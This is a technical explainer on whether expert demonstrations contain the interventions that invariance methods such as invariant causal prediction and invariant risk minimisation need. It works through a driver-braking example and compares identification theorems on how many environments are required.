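# Invariance methods and expert demonstrations: how to tell whether the data contain the interventions the methods need

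## What do invariance methods assume about a set of expert demonstrations?

Invariance methods are statistical techniques that learn from several groups of data and keep only the relations that hold in every group. They assume that a cause keeps producing its effect when circumstances change, while a coincidental correlation tends to disappear. Statisticians built early versions to find causes in data from sources such as gene experiments. Machine-learning researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks, and then to imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of people or programs that already do it well.

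The reasoning works only if something changed the coincidental correlations between groups without changing the causal relationships. An experimenter can arrange this in a laboratory. Recordings of experts usually come from ordinary work that wasn't designed this way, so anyone who applies an invariance method to them assumes that differences between the experts, or between their working conditions, had the same effect as an experiment.

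### Learning from experts

An expert dataset records the state, or situation, at each moment and the action the expert took. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents taken together, so a single dataset may mix the behavior of several drivers or programs.

The simplest way to use such a record is behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to predict the expert's action from the recorded state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the premise that the expert acts optimally, so the recorded action is the correct one for that state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions that the expert's behaviour appears to maximise, and then trains a machine to maximise that score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*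 (2026), a textbook, compares the two methods on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. With behaviour cloning, the robot learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the recordings. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good.

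Both approaches can fail because of spurious features, which predict the target in the data but are not among its causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, which then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass might hold in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, and the paper's remedy is to distrust links that vary between sources in this way. Demonstrations pose the same problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the learner trains to fool it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) reports that this classifier is prone to exploit spurious correlations, which the learner then optimises for.

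A driver's braking makes a small example that one can work through by hand. Let x be what the driver reacts to, say how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. Let a be the force on the brake pedal, and z a dashboard reading of brake pressure:

a = x + ε

z = a + η

Here ε is everything else that moves the driver's foot, and η is the gauge's error. All quantities are deviations from their average, so they have mean zero, and x, ε and η are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, with the driving story added and their noise level set to 1.

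Regressing a on both x and z across the pooled recordings gives the rule 0.5x + 0.5z. Since z − x equals ε + η, and the driver's ε and the gauge error η contribute equally to its variance, the best guess at ε is half of z − x. The rule has a mean squared error of 0.5, against 1 for the rule that uses x alone. It would also have the lower error on fresh recordings from the same car, so ordinary validation gives no reason to doubt it.

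Suppose someone disconnects the gauge and it reads zero. The pooled rule then predicts 0.5x, and its error rises to 1.25. If the gauge instead reads ten units too high, the error rises to 25.5. The error of the rule that uses x alone stays at 1 in both cases.

The example combines several moments into one, so the driver appears to consult a reading that its own next action will produce, which no driver, human or machine, can do. In real logs, drivers hold the brake over many consecutive frames, so a reading from a moment ago predicts the present action quite well. Researchers in imitation learning call the resulting failure causal confusion.

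### Causal models, interventions and environments

The equations for a and z, together with one that draws x at random, form a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one per variable, that each give the variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The equations have a direction, from cause to effect. Braking moves the gauge, but moving the needle by hand does not affect the brakes, even though the second equation can be solved algebraically for a.

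An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. Disconnecting the gauge replaces z = a + η with z = 0, and the driver brakes as before. An intervention can also be milder, such as a change in the size of η when the car gets a cheaper sensor. Interventions don't need an experimenter. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, are mostly interested in cases where the differences in the data came from unknown and poorly controlled changes, and their method does not require knowing which variables those changes affected.

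An environment is a group of data produced under one version of the causal model, such as the recordings of one driver or of one set of conditions. (In reinforcement learning, "environment" means the world in which an agent acts.) The target mechanism is the equation that produces the variable to be predicted. In the example, it is a = x + ε.

In a second environment, another driver works on busier roads in a car with a poorer gauge, so x and η both have variance 4. She brakes by the same rule as the first driver, with the same variance of ε.

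### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For every set of candidate variables, including the empty set, ICP tests whether the target depends on those variables in the same way in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of leftover error. It then returns the variables common to all the sets that pass. With unlimited data from the two drivers, the procedure runs as follows.

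| Variables used | Best rule, first driver | Error | Best rule, second driver | Error | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | no |
| x | x | 1 | x | 1 | yes |
| z | 0.67z | 0.67 | 0.56z | 2.22 | no |
| x and z | 0.5x + 0.5z | 0.5 | 0.8x + 0.2z | 0.8 | no |

Only the set containing x passes, so ICP returns x. ICP rejects the rule with both variables, although it has the smaller error for each driver separately, because the weight on z has to change between drivers.

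With finite data, the comparison becomes a statistical test at some level α, commonly 5%. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first predicts each environment's data from a regression fitted on all the others and checks whether the errors are larger than chance allows. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and tests whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. If the test is valid and the target mechanism is the same in every environment, the returned set contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the set of true causes is itself one of the sets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the set of true causes passes, the intersection contains only true causes.

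The guarantee protects against naming false causes, but not against missing real ones. If the environments are much alike, many sets of variables pass the invariance test, and few variables belong to all of them. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the method returns no causes. This failure is tolerable because the analyst can at least see from an empty answer that the data did not settle the question.

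ICP has practical limits too. It tests every subset of the variables, so the number of tests doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million at twenty. It also needs meaningful variables, but a camera frame consists of pixels, none of which is a cause of braking.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version that could learn its own features from inputs like images. Their principle, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is to find features on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every environment at once. As an optimisation problem it has two levels:

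minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), with Φ held fixed, in every environment e.

The function Φ turns the raw input into features, and w turns the features into a prediction, here a predicted action. The sign ∘ means applying Φ first, then w. Rᵉ is the risk, or average prediction error, in environment e, and Σₑ adds it up over the training environments. Without the second line, this would be pooled training. The second line requires that refitting w to any one environment alone, while keeping the features fixed, would not reduce the error there.

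In the driving example, if Φ passes on only x, the best w is 1 for both drivers, so the constraint holds. If Φ passes on x and z separately, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first driver and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. No single w is best for both drivers, so the constraint fails.

Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own inside the main one, which makes the exact version hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a single loss:

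minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w|w=1 Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is fixed at the number 1. For linear predictors, fixing w loses no generality, because doubling the output of Φ and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged. The term ∇w|w=1 is the gradient with respect to w at w = 1, which measures how fast the error would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. When the gradient is zero in an environment, no rescaling would reduce the error there, so w = 1 is already optimal. The squared gradient is the invariance penalty, and λ sets its weight. When λ = 0, the formula reduces to pooled training.

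Take the rule 0.5x + 0.5z, which was best for the first driver. In her data its error is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. In the second driver's data the error is 1.25 and the gradient is 1.5, which means that the predictions are too large, and the squared gradient is 2.25. The two environments together give a total of 1.75 + 2.25λ. The rule that uses x alone has an error of 1 and a gradient of zero for both drivers, so its total is 2 whatever the value of λ. Once λ exceeds 1/9, the causal rule has the lower total of the two. (The minimum over all linear rules still puts a little weight on z at any finite λ, and that weight shrinks towards zero as λ grows.)

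*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the same penalty to inverse reinforcement learning. The target is a label that marks a step of behaviour as expert-level, instead of the action, and the weights of the reward function replace w. In the simplest version of the model, the penalty for an expert is the squared distance between the average features of that expert's recordings and the average features of the behaviour that the current reward would produce. If the penalty is small for every expert, one set of reward weights fits each of them separately, not just their average.

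### The three assumptions

In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) requires that the environments not act directly on the target or change the mechanism that links the other variables to it. Ideally, they should also change the distribution of those other variables. He also assumes that the environments are known. For a set of expert demonstrations, this means assuming that the target mechanism is the same in every environment, that the environments change the other variables enough, and that the analyst knows which environment each demonstration came from.

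ICP and IRM need different versions of the first assumption. ICP, in its standard form, requires the whole distribution of the action given its causes to stay the same, including the noise. IRM, as Arjovsky and colleagues define it, requires only the average action given its causes to stay the same, and lets the spread vary within limits. If one driver has a jerkier foot, so that ε has variance 3, ICP rejects even the set containing x, while the rule "a equals x" still incurs no IRM penalty. A driver who brakes twice as hard at the same closing speed violates both versions.

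Researchers who work on demonstrations state this assumption explicitly. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) assume that the expert's action depends only on some underlying state, in the same way in every environment, and that everything else in the observations is noise specific to the environment. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all experts on a task optimise, at least in part, the same reward, because they all do the task well. That is plausible when there is only one narrow right way to do the task, but less so when there is room for style, since an expert's preferences then partly determine the action.

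The second assumption is that the environments differ in the variables that matter. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one large dataset do not count as different environments, because both follow the same distribution. Given two such halves, ICP returns the empty set, while IRM returns 0.5x + 0.5z because the pooled rule is optimal in both halves and so incurs no penalty. Nothing in IRM's output distinguishes this failure from a success. How much difference is enough depends on the method and on which variables the environments change, and is the subject of several identification theorems.

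Bica and colleagues require each training environment to be an intervention on some part of the observations that does not cause the expert's action. They acknowledge that their method cannot be used without at least two such environments. In their experiments they supplied the interventions themselves. For three simple control tasks, they appended copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. To records of intensive-care patients, they added a variable that agreed with the clinician's decision about mechanical ventilation with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Their method then matched 85.5% of the clinicians' decisions in the test environment, compared with 78.3% for behaviour cloning and 79.1% for behaviour cloning with the IRM penalty. This is decent evidence that a method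 can use suitable interventions when the data contain them, and that adding the IRM penalty to behaviour cloning may achieve little. Bica and colleagues argue that such correlations are common in hospitals. They may well be right, but their results do not test this, because they added the variation between environments themselves.

The third assumption, that the environment labels exist, often fails because of how the data are stored. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives two common formats for an expert dataset. One stores whole trajectories, each with a context such as a task description or the configuration of the surroundings. The other is a list of state-action pairs, with no place to record who was acting or under what conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same loss in a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions,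 but the makers of the popular version shuffled the writers together so that training and test data would look alike. Ovinnikov and colleagues instead keep each expert's demonstrations separate and treat this partition by source as a premise of their method.

Some labeling mistakes do more harm than others. Peters and colleagues show that merging two environments into one preserves ICP's guarantee, though ICP will tend to find fewer causes. The guarantee also holds if an analyst without labels splits the data on something the target does not influence, such as a condition recorded before the driver acted. Splitting on a consequence of the action can break the guarantee. Suppose the analyst divides the braking data into two environments, one with high dashboard readings and one with low readings. Rows with high readings are disproportionately those in which ε was positive, so the driver seems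 to brake harder than x warrants in that group and more softly in the other. The relation between a and x now differs between the groups, so ICP rejects it, even though every driver in the data followed it.

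## Which interventions must the data contain, and how many?

Two environments can differ greatly and still not differ in the way a particular method needs. We can show this by changing the variances in the braking example one at a time. In the first environment, x, ε and η all have variance 1, so the best rule is 0.67z from the gauge alone and 0.5x + 0.5z from both variables. The second environment keeps the driver's rule a = x + ε and the variance of ε, but may have busier traffic, a poorer gauge, both or neither. The best rule from x alone is x in every environment. With unlimited data, the other results are as follows.

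| What changes in the second environment | Best rule from z there | Best rule from x and z there | Sets that pass ICP's test | ICP returns | IRM returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the gauge (Var η from 1 to 3) | 0.40z | 0.75x + 0.25z | empty set, {x} | nothing | x |
| only the traffic (Var x from 1 to 4) | 0.83z | 0.5x + 0.5z | {x}, {x, z} | x | 0.5x + 0.5z |
| both | 0.63z | 0.75x + 0.25z | {x} | x | x |
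| neither | 0.67z | 0.5x + 0.5z | all four | nothing | 0.5x + 0.5z |

When only the gauge changes, the force on the pedal has variance 2 in both environments. The empty set therefore passes ICP's test along with {x}, and since the two sets have no variable in common, ICP returns the empty set. IRM also has two invariant rules, "always predict zero" and "predict x", and it selects "predict x" because that rule has the smaller error.

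When only the traffic changes, the best weight on z is Var ε / (Var ε + Var η), which doesn't depend on the traffic, so the rule 0.5x + 0.5z is equally good in both environments. ICP accepts both {x, z} and {x}, so it returns x, the variable they share. IRM again selects the invariant rule with the smaller error, but this time that rule is the wrong one, with an error of 0.5 against 1 for the rule that uses only x.

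ICP and IRM need different interventions because they handle multiple invariant answers differently. ICP intersects the invariant sets of variables, so it loses a cause whenever one of those sets omits it. IRM picks the most accurate invariant rule, so it keeps a spurious feature whenever using that feature makes an invariant rule more accurate. ICP therefore needs interventions on the causes, and IRM needs interventions that change how the spurious features relate to the target.

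Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, give conditions of this kind for many variables. In their model the target is a weighted sum of independent causes plus noise of fixed variance. Each spurious feature j equals αⱼ times the target, plus noise of variance σⱼ² and possibly some influence from the causes. The true set of causes can be identified if every wrong set fails in one of three ways:

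- If the wrong set only omits causes, the total contribution of the omitted causes must differ in mean or variance between some two environments.
- If it only adds spurious features, the sum of αⱼ²/σⱼ² over the added features must differ between some two environments.
- If it does both, the added features must not compensate exactly for the omitted causes.

In the braking example, α is 1 and σ² is Var η, so the condition on omitted causes is met if the traffic changes, and the condition on added features is met if the gauge changes. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if a spurious feature reverses its sign between environments, α² stays the same, but no single rule that uses the feature can be best in both.

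In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues used ten predictors. They started with one environment, added an identical one, then added a third in which every spurious relation had the opposite sign. The reversed environment helped most. Three environments of 25 rows, including the reversed one, were clearly better for finding the true causes than two identical environments of 50 rows. With a single true cause and identical environments, their method did poorly at every sample size tried. With two or three causes and enough rows, it could succeed even on identical environments, because their model assumes that the causes are independent of one another, which distinguishes them from effects of the target. ICP makes no such assumption and cannot identify any causes from identical environments.

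### Invariance of the distribution and invariance of the best predictor

IRM requires only the best prediction to stay the same, whereas ICP requires the whole distribution to stay the same. IRM's weaker requirement has an advantage and a drawback.

Unlike ICP, IRM can use changes in the target's own noise. If the second driver differs only in having the jerkier foot, with Var ε at 3, ICP rejects every set because it assumes this noise has the same distribution for both drivers. But the best weight on z rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and this change lets IRM return x.

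The cost is that more wrong rules count as invariant. ICP considers only whole variables, in or out, and checks the size of their errors too. IRM can mix variables in any proportion and doesn't check whether the errors stay the same size. Take any linear rule px + qz, and write s for p + q. With Var ε at 1, the invariance penalty is zero in an environment exactly when

Var x · s(s − 1) + (1 + Var η) · q² − q = 0.

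The rule that uses only x has s = 1 and q = 0, and it satisfies this equation for any traffic and any gauge. Two environments give two such equations in two unknowns, and these may have other solutions.

IRM can select a non-causal rule even when both variances change, unlike in the third row of the table. This happens when the traffic variance rises from 1 to 4 and the gauge variance rises only from 1 to 2. The causal rule satisfies both equations, but so does 0.26x + 0.60z. IRM selects the second rule because its errors are 0.54 and 0.96, while the causal rule's are 1 and 1. Pooled training on the same data gives 0.6x + 0.4z, which relies less on the gauge. If someone disconnects the gauge, the IRM rule has an error of 1.55 and the pooled rule has an error of 1.16.

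If the traffic had stayed the same, raising the gauge variance from 1 to 2 would have been enough for IRM to return x. Adding a second difference between the environments, the change in traffic, made IRM's answer wrong. With the traffic change held at 1 to 4, the gauge variance has to reach about 2.4 before IRM returns the causal rule again. ICP returns x throughout because it does not test mixtures.

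Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found failures of this sort on very simple problems that closely follow the examples used to motivate IRM. They too report that IRM can generalise worse than pooled training. They attribute the problem to a gap between the practical version, which checks only linear rescalings of the prediction, and the full definition. That gap doesn't explain the failure in the braking example, because the variables are Gaussian, so the best predictor from any mixture is linear anyway, and the bad rule also satisfies the full definition. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is extremely fragile to sampling, so calculations that assume unlimited data, like the ones here, probably make it look better than it would with finite data.

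### Interventions that are enough for ICP

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the causes of the target if the data come from a linear Gaussian model and contain the right interventions. One sufficient collection consists of an environment with no intervention and, for each variable other than the target, an environment with an intervention on that variable alone. Each intervention may fix the variable at a value other than its usual average, or rescale or shift the variable's noise. For twenty candidate variables, this collection has twenty-one environments.

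Two environments are enough if the second changes everything at once except the target's equation. In this version of the theorem, the noise of each variable other than the target is either multiplied by an independent random factor or shifted by an independent random amount. Peters and colleagues had in mind gene experiments whose side effects reach many genes, but the condition also resembles an ordinary change of circumstances, such as a move to a different city, which changes the traffic, the weather and the car together.

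A single intervention is enough to identify every cause if it acts on what Peters and colleagues call the youngest parent, a cause that all the other causes influence directly and that influences none of them. Suppose a driver brakes in response to rain and closing speed, and rain also affects closing speed. An intervention on closing speed alone then reveals both causes. If the analyst leaves out rain, the apparent effect of closing speed on braking depends partly on how closely closing speed follows rain, which the intervention changes. The analyst does not need to know which variable the intervention affected. The theorem assumes that the coefficients do not take special values that make effects cancel exactly.

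Interventions on effects of the target are much less informative because they only rule out those effects as causes. In the gauge-only row of the table, z appears in no passing set, but nothing confirms x as a cause. An intervention on a variable unrelated to everything else doesn't help at all.

Intervening on every cause is not always enough either. Peters and colleagues construct an example in which the target is x₂ + x₃ + ε, and x₃ equals −x₂ plus noise, so the two causes largely offset each other. One environment leaves both causes alone, the second fixes x₂ at zero, and the third fixes x₃ at zero. If the noise terms of x₂ and x₃ have the same distribution, the target's distribution is the same in all three environments. The empty set then passes the invariance test, and ICP returns nothing. The theorem rules out this case by requiring the fixed value to differ from the variable's usual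 average, which here is zero.

In another of their examples, the problem is the test rather than the data. A test that compares only means and variances, such as the faster of ICP's two standard tests, will miss an intervention that changes the shape of a cause's distribution but not its variance. A test that compares whole distributions could detect the change.

Adding environments never reduces what ICP can identify, as long as none of them alters the target mechanism. Each new environment can only eliminate sets of predictors that had passed the invariance test, so the intersection of the remaining sets can't shrink. With finite data, however, splitting the records into more environments leaves fewer rows for each test.

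### How the number grows when features are learned

ICP has a finite list of variable sets to eliminate. IRM learns features from raw inputs, which can be mixed in infinitely many ways, so its theory is based on counting how many mixtures each environment removes. In the braking equation above, the unknown quantities are s(s − 1), q² and q. Three environments give three equations. If none of the equations follows from the others, all three quantities must be zero, which leaves only x and the zero rule. In the failed example, adding a third environment with the original traffic and a gauge variance of 3 removes the rule 0.26x + 0.60z.

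Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result of this type. Let d be the number of observed dimensions and r the rank of the learned linear features, meaning the number of independent dimensions that they keep. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position", then a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all valid ones. General position means that the environments are not redundant. Formally, for every nonzero vector v, the vectors E[XXᵀ]v − E[Xε], one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions. X is the observed input and ε the noise in the target. Redundant sets are exceptional, in the sense that environments drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never form one.

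Unlike ICP's theorem, this one doesn't require Gaussian data or any particular type of intervention, and it allows the causes to appear in the observations only as part of a linear mixture. But it requires many environments. With ten observed dimensions, it requires more than 7 environments for features of rank 5 and more than 19 for features of rank 1. In the braking example, where d = 2 and r = 1, it requires more than three, although three independent environments are enough and two sometimes are.

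Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic and report that two environments often suffice in practice. One of their simulations had ten causal and ten spurious dimensions, for which the formula gives 12 environments at rank 10. With only three training environments, IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training or ICP in all eight variants. These environments differed greatly, with the standard deviation of some noise terms ranging from 0.2 to 5. The simulation is encouraging for data with a few very different environments, but it doesn't show that IRM would do as well with a few mildly different ones.

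The theorem applies if the features have rank r, but nothing in the IRM objective makes training settle on a particular rank. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead ask which solution minimises the objective. They consider classification, so in driving the label would be "brake" or "don't brake". Their model has causal features, whose relation to the label never changes, and dₑ spurious dimensions. Each spurious dimension has one average when the driver brakes and the opposite average when the driver doesn't, and these averages depend on the environment. The observed input is a mixture of all these features.

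If the mixture is linear, then apart from degenerate cases, the best predictor that uses only causal features is the minimum of the IRM objective if and only if there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, some invariant predictor uses spurious features and has a lower error.

The proof constructs that predictor, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two spurious readings, each with variance 1. In one car they average 2 and 1 when the driver brakes, and −2 and −1 when not. In another car they average 1 and 2, and −1 and −2. Each reading's relation to braking changes from car to car, but their sum averages 3 when the driver brakes and −3 when not in both cars, with the same variance. IRM therefore doesn't rule out the sum, and using it reduces the error. If both readings averaged 2 during braking in a third car, the sum would average 4 there, and its relation to braking would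 no longer be the same in every car. With dₑ spurious dimensions, finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment in dₑ unknowns, which is possible as long as the environments don't outnumber the unknowns.

The spurious combination may even predict braking better than the causes do. Suppose the driver brakes half the time, and a single causal feature with variance 1 averages 2 or −2 depending on whether the driver brakes. The causal rule then misclassifies 2.3% of moments in either car, while a rule based only on the sum of the two readings misclassifies 1.7%. In a car where both readings have the opposite sign, the rule based on the sum would misclassify 98%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely spurious solutions exist under fairly mild conditions, and argue that we should expect them when spurious dimensions far outnumber environments.

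Rosenfeld and colleagues require fewer environments than Arjovsky and colleagues, especially for images. For example, an image's 10,000 pixels might be a linear mixture of 10 causal and 50 spurious dimensions. For features of rank 10, the earlier formula requires more than 10,990 environments. The later result requires 51, because it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Real data may not contain even 51. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real, complex data to have fewer environments than causal dimensions, let alone spurious ones.

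Their model assumes that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment, so it corresponds to the gauge-only row of the table. That row has one spurious dimension and two environments, and IRM succeeds, as expected from the count. The example with a gauge variance of 2 has the same number of each, but the traffic changes too, and IRM fails. Having more environments than spurious dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee that IRM succeeds when the causes also change.

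### Nonlinear features

In the linear theory, each environment removes one degree of freedom. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend this to neural networks but could not find a suitable version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible predictor can be invariant near the training data but behave differently everywhere else, so such a version may not exist.

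The construction surrounds the average spurious features of each training environment with a ball large enough to contain nearly all the data from that environment. The predictor uses only the causal features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, as pooled training would. This barely affects the invariance penalty, because so few training points fall outside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and one natural choice of radius, that fraction is at most about 1 in 270,000, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

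If the spurious averages of a test environment are far enough from those of the training environments, almost all of its data fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained on pooled data. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong in more than about 97% of cases. Preventing this would require training environments that roughly cover the range of possible conditions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training should then do about as well.

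This existence proof shows that a low penalty on the training environments doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere, however many environments there are, as long as gaps remain between them. It doesn't show that training a network would produce such a predictor, which has to change its behaviour abruptly at the edge of each ball. Training an ordinary network may well produce something smoother. But if so, the reason would be the network's bias towards smooth functions, rather than the invariance penalty or the number of environments.

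### Three environments, if every noise term changes

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves a theorem that seems to contradict all this. It shows that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can identify the entire causal graph, with arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms and any number of variables. The mechanisms must all be the same in the three environments, and only the noise distributions may differ. The theorem also assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden variable influences two observed ones, and that the observed values uniquely determine the noise terms through a smooth function.

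The method looks for a variable that affects no other variable, such as the gauge reading:

1. For each environment, compute how the logarithm of the joint density changes as each variable increases slightly.
2. Subtract the result for each auxiliary environment from the result for the base environment. Because the mechanisms are the same, a term that comes only from the mechanisms cancels.
3. For each variable, divide the difference for one auxiliary environment by the difference for the other. If the variable has no effects, this ratio depends only on the variable's own noise and is independent of all the other variables. Otherwise it isn't.
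4. Put that variable last in the causal order, remove it and repeat.

The method needs two auxiliary environments because the ratio has two parts. This number stays the same however many variables there are, because each round reuses the same three datasets.

The main restriction is that the noise of every variable must shift, including the target's. The braking example shows why. Let k be the change in 1/variance of a noise term between the base and an auxiliary environment. The difference in step 2 is kη·η for the gauge, kε·ε − kη·η for the braking force, and kₓ·x − kε·ε for the closing speed. If the driver's noise has the same variance in all three environments, kε is zero. Each difference then contains only one noise term, which cancels in the ratio, so all three ratios are constants. A constant is independent of everything, so every variable looks as if it had no effects, and the causal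 order stays unknown.

Montagna and Locatello tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 rows per environment. They measured the share of true causal arrows that the estimated order ruled out. A random order rules out about 0.5 of them, while the estimated order ruled out about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Using five or seven environments instead of three brought no clear improvement, which supports the claim about the number of environments, though 0.3 is a sizeable error. They present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory, and acknowledge that shifting every noise term is a strong requirement in large graphs.

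### Why the numbers differ

To compare the results on one problem, suppose there are 10 causes and 50 spurious features, and any mixture of them has only 60 dimensions. Each theorem applies only if its other assumptions hold.

| Result | Environments | What must change | Target's own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, one variable at a time | 61 | each of the 60 variables in turn | must stay the same |
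| Peters and colleagues, all variables together | 2 | the noise of all 60 variables | must stay the same |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, features of rank 10 | 57 | enough to reach general position | may change |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear case | 51 | the averages of the spurious features | causes and target keep their relation |
| Montagna and Locatello | 3 | the noise of all 60 variables and the target | must change |
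| Zhang and colleagues | 2, if their conditions hold | the causes' contributions and the spurious relations | must stay the same |

Part of the explanation is that environments differ in how many variables they shift. One environment in which sixty variables shift independently can replace sixty environments that each shift one. We therefore learn little from counting environments or experts unless we also know what changed between them. Whether we can determine this from the recordings is a separate problem.

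The number of environments needed also depends on what the analyst observes. The results that need only two or three environments assume that the data already contain the meaningful variables, such as closing speed and brake pressure. The IRM results that need more environments allow the input to be a mixture of variables, as a camera image is, so the method has to exclude every combination of spurious features as well as each one separately. A log of a few well-chosen measurements may therefore need far fewer environments than video of the same drives.

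The methods also use different amounts of information from each environment. IRM checks only whether the same predictor is best in every environment. ICP compares the residuals too, and Montagna and Locatello use the joint density of all the variables. Using more information rules out more wrong answers per environment, but it requires more assumptions and makes estimation harder.

The last column of the table matters most for choosing a method. ICP's guarantee requires every driver to be equally steady, while the theorem of Montagna and Locatello requires their steadiness to differ, so no set of demonstrations can satisfy both. IRM allows either, but its guarantee requires many more environments. Someone who wants to use demonstrations from several drivers has to decide whether the drivers are equally steady, which depends on how people differ when they do the same task.

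## Do differences between experts count as interventions?

Whether a difference between two experts counts as an intervention depends on which equation it changes. An intervention has to leave the target's mechanism unchanged. The target is the expert's action in behaviour cloning, and whether a step is good for the task in inverse reinforcement learning. A difference between experts can change the mechanism for one target but not the other.

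### A causal model of one step

Ovinnikov and colleagues make the most explicit case for treating experts as interventions. Their causal model describes a single step of a demonstration. It contains the state s, the action a, the next state, and a label O that equals 1 if the step is expert-level. It also contains a variable for the environment the step came from, and an unobserved variable that may change with the environment. The state and the action determine the label through the reward r:

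P(O = 1 | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a)).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one extra unit of reward makes a step about 2.7 times as likely to count as expert-level. This equation is the target mechanism, which the method assumes is the same for every expert.

Pooling the experts' recordings creates the problem that invariance methods are meant to solve. Suppose forty drivers reach an airport by the coast road and one takes the motorway. A reward learned from the pooled recordings may treat taking the coast road as expert behaviour in itself, and a car trained on that reward would head for the coast road even when it is closed.

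According to Ovinnikov and colleagues, groups of demonstrations qualify as interventions when the experts faced different dynamics (the rules for how actions lead to new states), started from different states, or had different preferences. Experts with different preferences each maximise a slightly altered version of the task's true reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues attribute the variation in their own data to preferences.

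The table sorts these differences, and three others that matter in practice, by what they do to each target.

| What differs between experts | Does the rule for the label O stay the same? | Does the rule for the action stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| starting states | yes | yes |
| dynamics | yes, if the reward depends only on state and action | usually not |
| preferences | only if O refers to a goal that all experts share | no |
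| steadiness | yes | on average, but its noise changes |
| irrelevant features of the recording | yes | yes |
| things the expert saw and the recording lacks | not in general | not in general |

### Different starting states and different dynamics

Differences in starting state are the safest source of variation. A driver who starts in the north of a city encounters different roads than one who starts in the south, but the starting point changes neither the driver's rule nor the value of any particular turn.

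The drawback is that varying the starting state may not change enough else. Starting states affect which situations the expert meets, as busier traffic does in the braking example. There, a change in traffic alone was enough for ICP but not for IRM, because the gauge kept the same relation to braking. Different starting states would help IRM only if they also came with different gauges or changed some other spurious relation. Their influence also tends to fade during a long demonstration. For example, drivers who start in the north and south may end up on the same ring road.

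Different dynamics can change much more. A wet road alters what braking does, but not how much a driver values stopping in time. The reward stays the same while the behaviour changes, which is useful for inverse reinforcement learning. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics can yield a reward that transfers to new dynamics. Because expert demonstrations are expensive, they propose a way to choose which dynamics to collect demonstrations under next.

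The assumption can fail even here. Suppose a car is rewarded for stopping before a line. Full braking twenty metres from the line stops it in time on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the same state and action have a different chance of being expert-level. The rule becomes stable again if the label also depends on the next state, or if the state includes how wet the road is.

For behaviour cloning, a change of dynamics usually changes the target itself. A good driver brakes earlier in the wet, so the relation between closing speed and pedal force differs between dry and wet recordings. One policy can cover both if the log includes the road surface. Otherwise, an invariance method can't distinguish the change of surface from a difference between two drivers.

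### Different preferences

Preferences are harder to defend as interventions because they change the reward, and the label depends on the reward. Suppose two drivers are going to the airport, and the first adds 1 to the reward for turning onto the motorway while the second adds 1 for turning onto the coast road. By the formula above, the motorway turn is 2.7 times as likely as the coast turn to count as expert-level for the first driver, and the reverse holds for the second. The difference in preference has changed the target mechanism, which an intervention must leave unchanged.

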